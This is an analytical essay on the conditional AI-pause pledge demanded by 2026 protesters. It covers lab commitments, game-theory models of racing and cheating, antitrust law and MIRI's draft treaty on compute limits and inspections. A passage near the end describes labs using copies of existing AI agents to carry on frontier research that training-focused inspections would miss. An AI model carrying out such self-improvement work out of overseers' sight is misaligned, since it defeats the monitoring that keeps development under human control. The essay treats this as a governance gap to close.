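The organisers would have had a better case if they had complained that Anthropic's own documents were hard to follow. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company acknowledged that it had previously promised to reduce its models' risks whatever other developers did. But it did not say plainly, there or in the post, that it was withdrawing a commitment to pause. Anthropic had listed the changes in version 2.0 in detail in the policy's changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 only calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers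 to the post. Someone who read the post without knowing the 2023 text could easily have missed what Anthropic had removed.

### What Appendix A still promises

The event page also leaves out what replaced the old promise. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in certain circumstances, under two of the three commitments in Appendix A of version 3.0, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

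The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can.

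Anthropic's remaining commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to do as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's appendix does not mention a joint pause, but the rule about being in the lead could produce something like one. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese labs all verifiably stopped while Anthropic was close to a highly capable model. Anthropic would then have clear evidence that nobody else was about to build one, and its policy would require it to wait until it could show that the risk was contained. This is part of what the marchers were asking for, but it falls short of the pledge because Anthropic could resume once it was satisfied with its own safety argument, and because the rule does not apply to less capable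 models.

These commitments also do not cover the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no clear lead and its rivals would not all be safe, so neither of the rules about delay would apply. Anthropic called the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expected that it would often lack the information to know whether they applied, in which case it would use its own judgement. A public pledge of the kind the marchers wanted would have a simpler trigger, although the labs would still need to find out whether their rivals had stopped.

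### OpenAI's charter and its restructuring

The organisers' claim about OpenAI's charter refers to a real and unusual promise. In the 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for proper safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, and gave as a typical trigger that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

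The event page described OpenAI's charter as a commitment to stop competing "if another lab is closer to AGI", which is too broad. The charter also requires the other project to be near AGI, share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. OpenAI named no outside body to judge whether a project meets these conditions. By Amodei's forecast at Davos, some lab might already have been within two years of AGI as the charter defines it, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But for the commitment to apply, OpenAI would have to agree with that forecast and decide that a rival such as Anthropic was both ahead and trustworthy.

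Even then, the charter would not produce a pause, because OpenAI would give up its own project and help the leading one finish. The race would end, but work on AGI would continue. The clause is still useful to the marchers as a precedent because OpenAI had accepted in writing that safety might require it to stop competing, but it does not show that OpenAI would halt if everyone else did.

The charter was in force at the time of the march and was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Its standing has been less clear since 26 April, when *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list that omits the clause. *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (Euronews, 2026) pointed out the omission.

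The organisers also accused OpenAI of "weakening its safety commitments" while it turned itself into a for-profit company. They gave no example. The most likely one at the time was OpenAI's removal of all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, which Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune a month before the march. The new version says "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." That wording was already in the 2018 charter, alongside the promise to stop competing. The removal may signal the company's priorities to employees and investors, but a mission statement does not commit a company to any particular precaution, so the organisers' charge is plausible but unproven on this evidence.

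They were also out of date about the restructuring, which was finished by October 2025. OpenAI described the result as a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, governing a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation can make profits for its investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The term "for-profit" is therefore correct but leaves out the nonprofit in charge.

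### Musk's signature

Musk was the only one of the three chief executives with companies on the route who had publicly called for a pause. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter he signed was close to a conditional one, because it was meant to include all the key actors. Oddly, the organisers' event page did not mention that he had signed the letter, although his signature gave them an obvious question to ask him.

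Musk's signature was still weak evidence of what xAI would do. He signed as an individual, promised nothing on behalf of a company, and soon said he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause. He broke no promise by founding xAI within the year, but he had supported a pause in public and joined the race when it did not happen.

By January 2026 Musk was saying the world had entered the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. Chang put this to Hassabis, who called it "very premature". If Musk was right, the argument he had endorsed in 2023 had become stronger.

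The same month, during a public quarrel over OpenAI's early history, OpenAI accused Musk of "trying everything he can to slow down OpenAI for his personal benefit", Transformer reported. OpenAI had good reason to portray him that way, but competitors can dismiss any call for other people to pause as a tactic, which is a real difficulty with such calls. The marchers were asking Musk to include xAI in the pause this time.

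| Lab | Statement before the march | Condition attached | Was it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis thought he would advocate a pause (January 2026) | Every other company and every country pauses | No, he was answering a hypothetical question |
| Anthropic | It would pause scaling, delay releases, or both (September 2023) | Its protections fall behind its models | Yes, until Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
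| Anthropic | Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could "work out" their competition (January 2026) | The United States stops selling advanced chips to China | No, and he did not mention a pause |
| Anthropic | It will delay development and deployment (Appendix A, February 2026) | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained, or all competitors with such models are safer than it is | Yes, but voluntary and left to Anthropic's judgement |
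| OpenAI | It will stop competing with another project and assist it (charter, 2018) | The project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI first | Yes, with the details left to later agreements |
| xAI | Musk signed a call for a six-month pause (March 2023) | All key actors take part | No, he signed as an individual |

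## How the conditional pledge is meant to work

Stop the AI Race wanted the chief executives to turn remarks like Hassabis's "I think so" into a promise. The demand fits into one sentence, which helped attract marchers. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, gave the demand's "simplicity and clarity" as a main reason for joining a later march that July. But one sentence cannot settle the terms of an agreement between rivals. The organisers also reworded the demand several times, and some of the changes would matter to a lab deciding whether to sign.

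### How the wording changed

In September 2025, Trazzi asked Hassabis to say that DeepMind would halt if the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Stop The AI Race set a stricter condition in an early invitation to the march, written in February 2026. Each lab would halt its frontier work if "every other lab in the world credibly does the same", and outside auditors would check that the labs had halted.

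By the day of the march, Stop The AI Race had cut the mention of auditors and the word "credibly" from the condition. On the final event page, the formal demand referred to "every other lab", while the question for Amodei, Altman and Musk referred to "every other major AI company in the world". By July the organisers had combined the two versions and restored "credibly", but not the mention of auditors.

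| Version | Who else must act | What they must do | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to Hassabis, September 2025 | All the other major AI companies | Agree to halt | None stated |
| Early invitation, February 2026 | Every other lab in the world | Stop developing frontier models | "Credibly", with independent auditors |
| Formal demand, March 2026 | Every other lab | Pause frontier AI development | None stated |
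| Question to the three executives, March 2026 | Every other major AI company in the world | Pause | None stated |
| Demand quoted by Sloan, July 2026 | Every other major lab in the world | Pause frontier model development | "Credibly" |

The loss of the auditors mattered most. Under the March wording, a lab might have to pause just because its rivals said they had, which no careful executive would accept. The word "credibly" solves that problem, but without auditors each lab decides for itself whether to believe the others.

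### What the organisers left undefined

The organizers never listed the major labs. The word "major" excludes small start-ups from the condition, but someone still has to decide whether a company such as Meta counts, and add newcomers when they catch up.

Every version of the pledge that says "in the world" seems to include Chinese labs. In February, the organisers described their earlier request to Hassabis as covering every lab, "including in China and the US", but the formal demand in March named no country. An American executive could therefore have agreed while thinking only of American rivals, or while confident that a Chinese lab would refuse and the promise would never take effect.

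The organisers also did not say who would stop first. This is a serious gap, because every lab in the world could promise to pause if all the others paused, and they could all then go on training without breaking their word. The labs would need a rule that gets them from promising to stopping, such as a start date for the pause that takes effect once the last lab has signed. Trazzi's wording in September came closer to this, because it made DeepMind's halt depend on what the other companies agreed to do, whereas the later versions depend on what they have done.

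David Krueger, the keynote speaker at the protests, suggested an order of events, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Company leaders would agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China would do the same, and an international pause would follow. This explains why the campaign approached executives before governments. In the quoted passage, Krueger does not specify which company would stop its training run first.

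No version of the pledge said how long the pause would last or what would end it. The 2023 open letter had proposed a pause of at least six months. *Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett from the same year, proposed that all frontier developers pause when one of them found sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model, and resume only after analysing those abilities and meeting set safety thresholds. The marchers' pledge has no such test for resuming, and if each lab promises to pause only while every other lab is paused, any one of them can end the pause for everybody by starting again.

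### Why both labs race without a pledge

A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows what the pledge could change. Two equally capable labs must each decide whether to pause or race, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. If both pause, each gets 3, because they keep their places in the market and the danger falls. If both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

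| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for Lab A, meaning it does better by racing whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs that July.

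Now suppose each lab can promise to pause only if the other does, and someone can enforce the promise perfectly. If Lab A makes the pledge and Lab B refuses, both race and Lab A gets 2, the same as without the pledge. If Lab B accepts, both pause and Lab A gets 3. The pledge works because it rules out the two outcomes in which one lab stops alone. Lab A can no longer get 0 by pausing while Lab B races, or 4 by racing while Lab B pauses. This is the best argument for the marchers' demand, because it meets the labs' objection to stopping alone.

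*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates the difference between stopping alone and stopping together. In its economic model, three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Racing labs spend half their compute on this research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule chosen to best serve the labs' joint interests would cut the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab slowed to the level set by that rule, the others would cut their spending from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. One lab's restraint would achieve about 27 per cent of what the common rule could.

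These results depend heavily on the assumed inputs, and they support only part of what the labs say. In Gan's model, a lab that stops alone achieves much less than labs that stop together, but it still helps, and its rivals do not speed up in response. Gan adds that rivals could speed up if the commercial prize were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

Gan also concluded that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the marchers' pledge depends on labs responding when a rival breaks its promise, and the labs in this model cannot do so because they choose one level of research and stick to it.

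### Cheating and the chance of getting caught

Perfect enforcement is the least realistic part of the example. Suppose both labs pledge to pause and one secretly keeps training. Let q be the probability that someone catches it, after which both labs race. The cheat gets 4 if it escapes notice and 2 if it is caught, so it can expect 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q. Keeping its pledge would get it 3, which means cheating is better for it whenever q is below one half. It can expect 3.4 from cheating if the chance of detection is 30 per cent, but only 2.4 if the chance is 80 per cent.

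The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen and rises with the reward for winning. If a lab that raced alone got 10 instead of 4, the chance of catching it would have to exceed seven in eight. Executives who believe the first company to build AGI will win nearly everything should therefore want much stronger verification than those who expect to share the market.

The speed of detection also matters, because the calculation assumes that a cheat loses its whole advantage once caught. If it keeps enough of a head start to end up with 3 instead of 2, cheating is the better choice unless detection is certain.

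Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled this problem with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms face a growing risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. They can avoid the risk by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. One way to sustain pacing is the threat that if either firm stops, both will race forever.

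Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them. A longer period lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. If the danger is moderate, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length. If the danger is high enough, pacing holds however long the delay, because neither firm wants to get far ahead of safety even in secret. This suggests that a pledge needs some way to monitor work inside the labs, since watching what they release would reveal cheating too late.

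### If the labs would rather pause together

A chief executive who seriously fears human extinction might not want to build a dangerous system even with no competitors. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore be the wrong model, because it assumes that a lab's favourite outcome is to race while everyone else stops.

Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 in the example represents this. Each lab now prefers to pause if the other pauses, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Pausing together and racing together are both stable outcomes, and both labs prefer pausing together. A lab's only reason not to pause is doubt that its rival will. With these numbers, it should pause if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will too. The inspectors' job is therefore to reassure each lab that the other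 is pausing, rather than to remove a temptation to cheat.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which of the two kinds of game the firms play depends on how dangerous the technology is. At low risk, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. At high risk, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer a stable strategy. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and both firms would earn more by pacing.

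The boundaries depend on three quantities. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. Pacing is possible when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing remains stable until it exceeds (1 − g)α. In one of their examples, g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both pacing and racing can hold. Even there, although both firms want the same outcome, a leader that slows down first against a rival determined to race gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and makes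 pacing easier to sustain.

Other models produce different results because they assume different stakes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025) sets out conditions under which universal acceleration is the only stable outcome, even though everyone would do better with restraint. It also notes that results in this field depend on the numbers chosen as inputs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to two countries that can race or pause on the way to superintelligence. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is.

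Nobody can measure these quantities in the real industry, and the executives may disagree about them. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace. Leaders in an assurance game would say this, but so would a leader in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped his rivals would slow down.

### One refusal is enough

Adding more labs makes agreement harder in either game, because the pledge requires all of them to join. If six labs are needed and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all six join is about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each lab would have to be about 98 per cent likely to join.

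The labs' decisions would probably not be independent. An executive whose five rivals have signed is under more pressure to sign than one who goes first, and the campaign counted on this when it went from lab to lab. But the last lab to decide has the most bargaining power. It can demand a concession, or it can refuse because it prefers to keep racing, in which case the other five pledges have no effect.

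Requiring five labs instead of all six would raise the chance of success in the example to 89 per cent, but the five would have to accept that one lab was still racing, which they all say they cannot do. They might tolerate a lab two years behind the frontier, but not one that is level with them. A sensible agreement would therefore define "major" by how close a lab is to the frontier.

Competition also gets fiercer as the number of labs grows, at least in Gan's main calculations. When two labs race, they spend 11 per cent of their compute on making AI more capable. The share rises to 50 per cent with three labs and 95 per cent with four, the most the model allows. With more labs, a pause would achieve more but be harder to arrange.

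### Whether the pledge is only talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not itself change anyone's payoff and nobody can enforce it. The pledge is cheap talk until auditors or a contract back it. A lab that never intends to stop can make the pledge as easily as one that does, and can gain if a rival believes it and stops first. A racing lab gains from its rival's pause in the assurance game too, where it gets 2.5 if the other lab pauses and 2 if the other races. An executive's promise alone should therefore not reassure a rival much.

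One reply is that breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation. That may not be enough to deter one, since Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause less than a month before the march and carried on. Another reply is that refusing to make the pledge would be informative. If a lab says only competition prevents it from pausing, but won't promise to pause if its competitors do, people may reasonably doubt that explanation. The lab could have other reasons for refusing, such as legal advice, but an executive would at least have to state a reason.

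A lab could also show that it means what it says by accepting a burden, such as letting independent auditors in before any pause began. This would expose the lab to scrutiny while leaving it free to race. The February wording hinted at such a step, and the organisers weakened their demand by cutting that wording.

A related complaint is that the pledge gives every lab an excuse to wait for the last one. The wording does allow this, and the criticism is fair, because a lab can say "we will stop when they do" for years. It would apply much less if each lab promised to stop on a set date, such as the first day of the month after the final signature. No lab would then have to stop first, and everyone could see which ones had not signed.

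A lab could stop on its own, but refusing to do so does not prove that it is insincere about stopping together with its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that stops alone gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Some critics nonetheless think that talk of conditions is itself the problem. When executives and employees of the big labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking Washington for a way to slow AI down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

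### Critics who answer a different proposal

Sinofsky's remark resembles a habit that Alexander complained about in an essay the month of the march. The essay is a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a mutual pause, and an opponent repeatedly replies that America must not pause unilaterally. The supporter keeps suggesting better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, or that a pause might delay the benefits of AI, but the opponent takes up none of them.

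Alexander's supporter also suggests some answers. Each country could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than under past nuclear agreements. The two countries could agree in advance on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that would end it, neither of which is in the marchers' pledge. People could keep using existing chatbots during a pause. Alexander was writing about governments, but the marchers' demand is misunderstood in the same way, as reporting on the hunger strikes had already shown.

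Alexander's supporter says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause." That is true of the main organisations he quotes, but not of everyone. Reichstadter had asked Anthropic for a unilateral pause six months earlier. One reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the 2023 open letter did not explicitly call for an international agreement. Another suspected that many supporters would want America to pause even if China refused.

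Several readers accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. He answered that about 80 per cent of the articles he had read against a pause followed this pattern. The following week, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he repeated his complaint that good objections existed but the debate seldom reached them.

His readers supplied some, the most substantial being that China might keep to an agreement for several years while it built chip factories, and then start cheating. Even if America noticed at once and resumed at full speed, its lead would have shrunk or disappeared. In the two-lab example, if the lab that is behind gains ground during the pause, so that a return to racing gives it 2.5 instead of 2, the chance of catching it cheating has to exceed two thirds instead of one half. Its temptation to cheat grows as the pause goes on.

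The agreement could address this by including chip production, as the reader who raised the problem suggested, though that would require much more than a promise from the heads of AI companies. Another reader argued that China's weakness in chips was a reason to negotiate soon, because China would have less to gain from a pause once it caught up. Both points seem right, and together they favour an early agreement with a fixed date for review.

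One reader objected, more cynically, that both governments would want to cheat and might deliberately negotiate weak inspections. The public would then see a treaty to pause while secret military projects continued. Someone else replied that even this would slow AI development, since the companies would lose their commercial motive and could no longer improve their systems through public use. The first reader answered that safety research would suffer more, because outside researchers would be studying old models while governments built new ones in secret. Auditors independent of both governments would reduce this danger, but both governments would have to let them in.

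### Antitrust law

Even labs that trusted one another might break the law by agreeing to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example. Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. For less clear-cut agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and ask whether the good effects on competition outweigh the bad.

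*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett described.

| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because the labs have made no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* |
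| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails | Real, but the labs could argue for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The marchers' pledge falls somewhere between the first two. An executive who answers a protester's question has not made an agreement with anyone, but if six executives make matching promises, each conditional on the others, a prosecutor could argue that they have reached an agreement in public. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a violation when competitors merely watch and respond to one another, so the labs would have a defence. But to work, the pledge needs features such as a start date, a list of members and a shared auditor, and each of these makes it look more like a contract.

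Felstead found a similar problem in the clause of OpenAI's charter about helping a rival that is close to AGI. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

Even if a friendly administration declined to prosecute labs for agreeing to pause, state attorneys general and private companies could bring antitrust cases. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on how labs may coordinate on safety. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

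Gan thinks the law could distinguish an agreement about the pace of research from one about prices, and notes that the Department of Justice already applies the rule of reason to some joint research and standard-setting. But Gan also sees a drawback to an exemption, since a pause would protect the companies that are already ahead. The safest route is for the government to require the pause. That fits Krueger's plan, in which the executives' promises come first and an agreement between states follows. Under that plan, an executive only has to say publicly that the company would stop if the others did, which carries the least legal risk.

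### A pledge for employees

Two months after the march, a post on an online forum described a similar bargain that would not need the executives. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that the people who build the models each promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign the same statement. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author left N and K open and wanted to survey lab employees first to find out what they would accept.

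A moratorium in biology inspired the pledge. Researchers working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, agreed to stop because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

This plan is more precise than the marchers' demand in several respects. It names seven labs, including Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its condition is a number of signatures, so nobody has to wait for a colleague to stop first. It also has a fixed minimum length. A website would keep the names secret until every lab had reached the required number. Until then, it would publish a running total for each company without identifying the company. An employee could therefore sign early without becoming the only known dissenter at work.

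The promise would also be harder to dismiss as empty talk, because signers would risk their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The author thought even an unfinished list would impress the public more than another open letter, because the people on it would have offered to give something up.

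But each lab still has a veto, and this is a slightly bigger problem with seven labs. If each had a 90 per cent chance of reaching its number, all seven would do so only 48 per cent of the time. The author asked readers whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile. Any way of confirming that a signer worked at a lab also carried some risk that the employer would find out, and the author could not lead the project personally.

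How much a walkout would slow the labs depends on how much they still need their staff. One reader thought progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the labs still needed them, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to make a major difference.

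## What would stop during a pause, and how compliance could be checked

A lab that made the pledge would need to know which work to stop, and its rivals would need a way to check that it had stopped. The organisers want labs to end new training runs for models larger or more general than existing ones. People could keep using today's models, and companies could still build narrow applications, which do one kind of task. Labs would move staff from frontier training to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

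The campaign cites as its blueprint *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The draft is much stricter than the organisers' summary, so a lab executive could accept the summary but reject most of the draft. The treaty would ban even new training runs far smaller than those the labs already carry out. It would also restrict research and could last for decades.

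### Borderline cases

The organisers' rule is clearer about building a bigger model from scratch than about improving a model the lab already has. After pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, labs train a model further on material such as worked problems and graded answers. This post-training can make the model more capable without making it larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at typically less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

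MIRI's draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans such runs above 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a lab could use at most about a thousandth of that compute on one round of changes. The draft's article on training has no rule for adding up successive rounds, so a lab might try to split a large job into pieces, though inspectors would have to approve every piece above 10²² FLOP.

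The organisers' rule seems to allow research on more efficient training methods, because finding one is not the same as training a frontier model. But such a method would let the next model reach the same ability with less compute. MIRI's team would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis could continue. The team concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to make a long halt last.

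AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are the most awkward case. A lab could stop all training but set thousands of copies of its existing model to work on better training methods, using chips it already owns. It would not be starting a larger training run, and the organisers would let people keep using existing models. But the lab would still be carrying out most of the loop of recursive self-improvement that the marchers feared, and it could apply everything its agents had discovered as soon as the pause ended.

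MIRI's draft would forbid a lab from doing restricted research in this way, but most of its inspections are designed to catch training. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI much just by running. That judgement was soon out of date, since Amodei wrote thirteen months later that AI was starting to speed up its own development. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, who co-wrote the draft, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

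Scher suggests monitoring what people ask models to do, or restricting chips so that they run only approved models. Copies of an AI system are much harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring the copies closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. The pledge would need a similar rule against using existing models for frontier research, because without one a lab could comply with the pledge and still do the work that worried the marchers most.

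### Coordinated pausing, an earlier design

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 coordinated pausing scheme, which sets safety thresholds for resuming, also ties the start of a pause to a test for dangerous abilities. When a model fails the test, its developer pauses certain research and development and tells the other labs, which pause related work.

This design improves on the pledge by giving the labs a reason to stop on a particular day and a condition for starting again. It would also disrupt their work little if no model turned out to be dangerous. But it depends on tests that produce clear results in time, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that they often do not.

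A failed test also comes after someone has built the dangerous model. Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, concludes in *The Closing Window* that preventing the training of dangerous models is far easier than containing them, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips in a single cluster can run the finished model. Barnett adds that the weights of the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

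That is a strong argument for stopping early, but doing so means giving up useful models that would have proved harmless. The marchers' pledge avoids the testing problem at the start of a pause, but the labs would still face it when deciding whether it was safe to resume.

### Who would sign the MIRI draft, and what it would ban

The United States and China would lead the governments signing the draft agreement. They would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Other countries would join as members, and some might later gain seats on the council. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

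Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect a smaller pause to buy little time. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute.

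| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of exemption |

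The main limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The largest training runs now use at least a hundred times that much. New models would therefore have to be much smaller than today's frontier models, though people could keep using the existing ones. Self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations could qualify for exemptions.

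MIRI's team chose a low limit partly because algorithms may improve, and admits that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include a specific ban: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand even though their proponents all favour strict limits, which suggests that any single number is a guess.

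### From FLOP to chips and days

Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft focuses on clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Labs have widely used the H100, an Nvidia chip, for training, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of larger clusters would have to register them and keep them in monitored facilities, but would still own the chips.

The number 16 is based on how long a cluster that small would take to reach the banned amount of computation. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision the draft assumes. In practice, training doesn't use all of that capacity, so the calculation uses half, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴.

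- Sixteen chips perform 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.32 × 10⁷ seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 731 days, or two years.

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore break the main limit, but only by running them continuously for two years. The same chips would reach the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in 7.3 days.

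The limit on further training is less secure. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so a small group could break it by training an openly available model further, without owning a cluster large enough to require registration. The chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes would be an obstacle with the largest models, whose weights alone nearly fill it, but less so with smaller ones. The technical body could lower the cluster limit, perhaps to eight H100s, but there would then be more sites to find.

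### Registration, inspection and punishment

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would report their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable for the smallest clusters. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s would be monitored from the first day, but clusters of around 16 are not expected to be registered until the second year.

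Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. At the facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

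A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so America or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services, and a veto would look suspicious. Even so, the veto is a weakness in a treaty meant mainly to let those two countries check on each other.

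A member accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then impose closer monitoring, demand that the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage an AI project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the hardware, even if the offending country had not signed the agreement. The attacking member would have to publish its reasons, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

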